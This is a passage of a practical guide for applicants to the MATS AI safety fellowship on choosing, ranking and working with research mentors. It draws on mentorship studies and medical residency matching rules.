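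Mentees who were more similar to their mentors were more satisfied with them, though the effect was modest. Of the six characteristics, only gender was significantly linked to satisfaction on its own. A better match between the skills wanted and the skills on offer did not significantly predict how much mentees learned or how many papers and grants they produced. The study had few pairs and allowed only nine months for papers to appear, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

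Its most useful result for interpreting MATS's surveys is that satisfaction with a mentor had almost no correlation with research output (−0.01). Almost everyone was satisfied, which makes a relationship hard to detect, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about treating a rating of 8 out of 10 as a sign of productive research. Mentees who were more satisfied with the programme's peer groups did tend to have higher output. However, the setting was very different from MATS. These mentees already had research positions, and the programme required only an hour a month with the mentor and deliberately did not seek a perfect match of research interests. The similarity score also left out feedback, pace and independence, which make up much of working-style fit at MATS.

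Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied the size of mentors' groups in a much larger sample in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. They combined records of who trained whom with publication data for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They measured group size by counting the people a mentor had trained within five years before or after a given mentee's graduation, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest. A mentee "survived" in academia if they trained at least one person within 25 years.

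In the 1990s, survival rates were 30 to 40 per cent lower for mentees from big groups. Those who survived tended to train more people and receive more citations than survivors from small groups. This may be partly because big groups offer better training or contacts. But if more people drop out of big groups, those who remain may also have been stronger or more determined from the start.

Xing and colleagues then compared mentees who were alike in other measured respects. Mentees from big groups were still less likely to survive, as were those whose mentors published a great deal each year. The mentor's seniority mattered much less. Having a mentor with a longer career was a slight advantage in chemistry and neuroscience and a slight disadvantage in physics. Mentees who had written more papers with their mentor did better later on, and within big groups, survivors tended to have written more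 of these papers.

The researchers take this as evidence that a mentor's attention matters, especially in a big group. But they used shared papers as an imperfect substitute for attention, and a mentor may write more papers with the students who already look most promising. A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 (University of Copenhagen, 2025). When announcing it, NERDS, a co-author's research group, described itself as fairly big but with several mentors who are not too busy. A large group can apparently avoid some of the problem by having more than one mentor, as some MATS streams already do.

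The study followed people who had graduated by 1995 and had usually spent years under one mentor. The main MATS programme lasts only twelve weeks, and fellows can also turn to a research manager and their peers. The study also counts people as dropouts if they never train anyone in academia, even if they do excellent research at a company, which is the kind of job many MATS fellows want. The 30 to 40 per cent difference therefore doesn't estimate how much worse those fellows would do in a large stream, but the findings give an applicant reason to ask how a prolific mentor with many fellows divides their time.

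## How to investigate mentors, rank them and work with the one you get

Applicants have to do most of their investigating before they rank streams, because mentors now interview them afterwards. It makes sense to start with public information and save questions that take other people's time until there is a shortlist.

### What to find out before contacting a mentor

Applicants first need to decide what they want from a mentor. In MIT's *Interviewing for grad school is a two-way street*, a student who came from a stable industry career says this was tough but led to a confident choice. Past projects are probably a better guide than general preferences. An applicant might recall what got a project moving again the last time it stalled for a week. If a colleague found a bug, the applicant may need a mentor who reads code. If somebody persuaded them to drop the idea, the mentor's research judgement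 matters more, and an hour a week with them may be enough.

The next step is to read the stream descriptions and note what is missing. MATS's *Stream overview* for a theoretical stream in London explains that fellows will try several problems and work almost entirely on one by the third week, but it doesn't give meeting hours or reply times. For autumn 2026, MATS listed a two-mentor stream on scheming (AI models secretly pursuing their own aims) in which fellows might work more with one mentor than the other, depending on the project. Anyone who applies because of one mentor should ask which projects that mentor will supervise.

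Old papers can be a poor guide to what a mentor wants to work on now, as the applicant with twelve interviews in 2024 discovered. The applicant had read each mentor's papers closely, as if preparing for a quiz. This helped with unfamiliar subjects, but in retrospect the applicant would have spent more of the time thinking up follow-up research. A mentor's latest posts and talks take less time to go through, and if they don't match the stream description, a short email can clear up which is current.

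The 2023 fellow who listed the ways mentors differ thought former fellows were the best source of information about a mentor, and guessed that most would answer a short personal message with specific questions. Second-hand impressions are less reliable but still useful for comparing mentors. Applicants can find names in the author lists of a mentor's recent papers, so that they don't hear only from people the mentor recommends. *Questions for advisors*, a guide for prospective doctoral students, recommends talking to students without their advisor present.

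Former fellows may be guarded even in private, because they may still need a reference from the mentor. Asking them for facts, such as how long meetings usually lasted and what happened the last time they got stuck, is safer than asking for an overall verdict.

### What to ask the mentor

One mentor who replied to the 2023 list guessed that many mentors don't volunteer this kind of information but will share it if asked, especially once they have decided they want the applicant. These eight questions, some adapted from a University of Maryland list for prospective doctoral students, cover much of what stream descriptions leave out:

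1. How many hours a week did you spend with each fellow in the last cohort, and how many were one-to-one?
2. How many fellows will you take this time, and will anyone else supervise them?
3. How quickly do you usually reply on Slack, and will you be away for any of the programme?
4. Who chose your last fellows' projects, and how long did that take?
5. Do you read fellows' code and comment on their drafts?
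6. If you thought a project was going wrong, how would the fellow find out?
7. What would you want to see by week twelve before endorsing an extension?
8. Could I talk to one of your former fellows?

Hours are worth asking about even though MATS promises at least one a week, because a research manager writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the default weekly meeting is 30 minutes. The question about week twelve is adapted from the MIT student, who learned more by asking advisors how they could tell a student was ready to graduate than by asking how long students took.

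A mentor who gives a vague answer, such as "it depends on the project", may still be available. A first-time mentor has no last cohort to describe, and an experienced one may have given different fellows very different amounts of time. The applicant can ask what happened with the most recent fellow, or what an ordinary week would look like. If the answer is still vague, it is safer to plan on the minimum that MATS promises. A specific offer, even of only half an hour, is more useful for planning than a promise of "plenty of support".

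A slow reply to an applicant's email is even weaker evidence, because the mentor may have many applicants. One mentor in 2024 had 200 candidates for a single place and interviewed nine.

Applicants can ask the mentor questions in the interview, but time is short. In 2024, most of the interview was spent discussing research ideas, though a few mentors asked nothing and only offered to answer questions. An applicant should probably prepare two questions and save the rest for email. Discussing ideas also shows the applicant a little of how the mentor responds to a half-formed plan.

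Few applicants will get to compare mentors as the 2024 applicant did, who had nine interviews in one week and five acceptances. MATS now sends each successful applicant a single offer, so nobody can choose among several. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, about two-thirds of the people at the stream stage in summer 2026 received a work test or other serious interest from at least one stream. Mentors ranked far fewer, and a third of those they ranked ended up on a waiting list.

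Most applicants therefore choose a mentor mainly through where they apply and how they rank mentors. Applying only to a few famous people would be risky. The 2024 applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them. The applicant's other interviews were with mentors who had set no questions or whose questions the applicant had not answered. Another person, who applied to several AI safety fellowships in late 2025, spent about 13 hours on MATS stream applications. Their only invitation came from a mentor they had not applied to, who set a work test but made no offer. For a similar programme, this person recommended applying to about five projects, and not just those with famous mentors.

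### A worked comparison

Suppose an applicant is choosing between two mentors. Mentor A is a senior researcher with an exciting agenda who meets four fellows as a group for one hour a week and replies to messages within two days. Mentor B is less well known, meets each fellow alone for an hour every Monday and Thursday, and replies the same day.

| | Mentor A (invented) | Mentor B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
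| Scheduled time over 12 weeks | 12 hours, shared by four fellows | 24 hours, one-to-one |
| Time on the fellow's own project | 3 hours, if shared equally | 24 hours |
| Longest wait after the fellow asks for help | 2 days | Same day |
| Longest wait if the fellow hasn't noticed the mistake | 7 days | 4 days |

A's fellows also learn from each other's projects, so the group meetings are probably worth more than three hours to each of them. Even if all 12 hours were equally useful, B would offer twice as much.

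Fast replies help only when a fellow knows something is wrong. A fellow who unknowingly sets up an unfair comparison between two models won't send a message about it. The mistake lasts until a meeting, which could mean a week with A, or longer if the group runs out of time before reaching the fellow's results.

The applicant should still check whether B can keep the promise. Two hours a week is easy with one fellow, but four fellows would take eight hours, probably on top of a full-time job.

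B looks like the better choice for someone starting a first research project without a clear idea of their own. Someone with several finished papers might prefer A, because they can find most of their own bugs and 15 minutes of expert advice on which question to pursue might save them a month. A may also be better for an applicant whose project only A understands, since B would spend much of the time learning the background.

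An active co-mentor could remove most of B's advantage. If a postdoc in A's group met each fellow for two hours a week and read their code, A's fellows would get as much individual supervision as B's and would also benefit from A's judgement. The applicant would need to confirm this with the postdoc, because A may have offered the postdoc's time without telling them.

The need for a strong reference also favours A, provided A gets to know the fellow's work. After three hours of discussion, though, A may have little to write about beyond the final result. Former fellows can say whether A wrote references for them and how closely A had followed their projects.

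### How to order the list

Applicants may wonder whether to rank their favourite stream first or the one most likely to take them. Some matching systems make this choice easy. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which places new doctors in training posts in the United States, uses a method economists call applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* explains that a computer first tries to place each applicant in their top choice. If that programme doesn't want the applicant, the computer tries the second choice, and so on down the list.

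Each placement is tentative. If a programme is full and the computer proposes someone it ranked higher, the lowest-ranked applicant there loses their place and moves on to the next choice on their own list. Ranking an unlikely favourite first therefore doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at later choices, which can still accept them after filling up. Economists have proved that no applicant can get a better place under this rule by ranking dishonestly, as long as they can list as many programmes as they like.

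CaRMS, which runs the equivalent match in Canada, gives applicants the same advice. Its *Learn how to optimize your match* warns that someone who ranks a safer programme first could match there and never know whether they could have got into their favourite.

MATS applicants can't assume they have this guarantee, because MATS doesn't name its matching rule. Under some other rules, honest ranking can lose an applicant a place. Suppose a programme permanently fills places starting with everyone's first choices. An applicant ranks mentor A first and mentor B second, and A chooses somebody else. B would have preferred this applicant, but has already given their only place to a person who ranked B first. Under deferred acceptance, B could still have given the place to the applicant they preferred. MATS has published nothing to suggest that it fills places permanently in this way, or to exclude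 the possibility.

Before ranking mentors, applicants should ask MATS which matching rule it uses, whether mentors see applicants' rankings before making their own, and whether applicants can change their lists after interviews. CaRMS keeps the lists confidential, so a programme can't mark an applicant down for ranking it third. MATS does not say whether its lists are confidential.

Without those answers, ranking mentors in true order of preference is still the sensible default. An applicant who doesn't know the rule can't tell which tactical change would help, and could easily give up a favourite for no benefit. But an applicant who only slightly prefers mentor A to mentor B, and thinks B is much more likely to accept them, loses little by putting B first.

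An applicant's ranking should reflect the whole arrangement, including the mentor's time and working style, not just the agenda. One way to build it is to compare two streams at a time and ask which offer the applicant would accept if both arrived today. For a pool of mentors such as the Anthropic Stream, the comparison should use a typical mentor in the pool, not the most famous one. There is no limit on the number of streams, so it makes sense to include every stream the applicant would be glad to join and leave out any they would turn down.

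### The first weeks

MATS describes the early weeks as a time when fellows learn how their mentor prefers to work and what counts as good progress. Fellows can learn this faster by asking at the first meeting who will choose the project and by what date, how blunt the feedback will be, and what to bring each week. What to bring varies by mentor. Team Shard's mentors went through slides, while MATS's *Summer 2026* lists an AI control mentor who uses the weekly hour to go through the fellow's research log. A short message after the meeting, summarising what the two agreed, lets the mentor correct any misunderstanding.

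Fellows should answer a busy mentor's messages quickly and report bad news early. A fellow who admits in week three that the main experiment has failed has nine weeks to try something else. MATS says that people who do well in the programme are willing to revise or abandon their first ideas. Opening the meeting with the failed experiment leaves time to discuss it.

Research managers can help fellows prepare. In *About my Job*, a manager who worked mostly with extension fellows in London in 2025 describes weekly meetings of about half an hour to discuss what the fellow was unsure about and needed from the mentor. The manager could also tidy the notes for the mentor and remove anything sensitive. But this manager found it hard to challenge fellows, and warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. Fellows might therefore ask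 their manager what the weakest part of their plan is.

It also helps to meet the other fellows early. *My advice for incoming SERI MATS scholars* recommends socialising at the start, because a fellow who knows what everyone works on will know whom to ask later. The writer was only somewhat sure how useful this is, but it takes little effort because fellows already eat and work together.

### When the match goes badly

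If the fellow still has no project after two weeks, the fellow and mentor may each be waiting for the other to decide. The fellow should write down two possible projects, recommend one and ask the mentor to choose by a set date. If the mentor keeps adding tasks that leave no time for the fellow's own question, the two need to discuss the fellow's role again, preferably before the research plan is due midway through the programme.

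A mentor who cancels or shortens meetings may still manage a fixed 20-minute call or written comments on a document. If the mentor misses two meetings in a row, the fellow should tell the research manager, whose job includes advocating for fellows. Managers can take difficult cases to a senior colleague.

Sometimes a mentor has enough time but can't help with the technical problem. Another fellow, a different mentor or a researcher who has published on the problem may be able to, and the research manager can make introductions. If the mentor's feedback isn't helping, the fellow can ask for the kind they need. "What would you change first?" is a better question for a quiet mentor than "Does this look all right?" A fellow who finds the criticism discouraging can ask which parts of the work are worth keeping.

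Some conflicts need help from outside the stream. The MATS FAQ doesn't describe a procedure for changing mentors, so a fellow who wants to switch, or to add a co-mentor, should ask their research manager while there is still time to start again. Fellows can respond to poor fit by adjusting how they work, but they should not try to fix misconduct that way. MATS has a feedback form that only its two co-executive directors can read, and another that goes only to its board.
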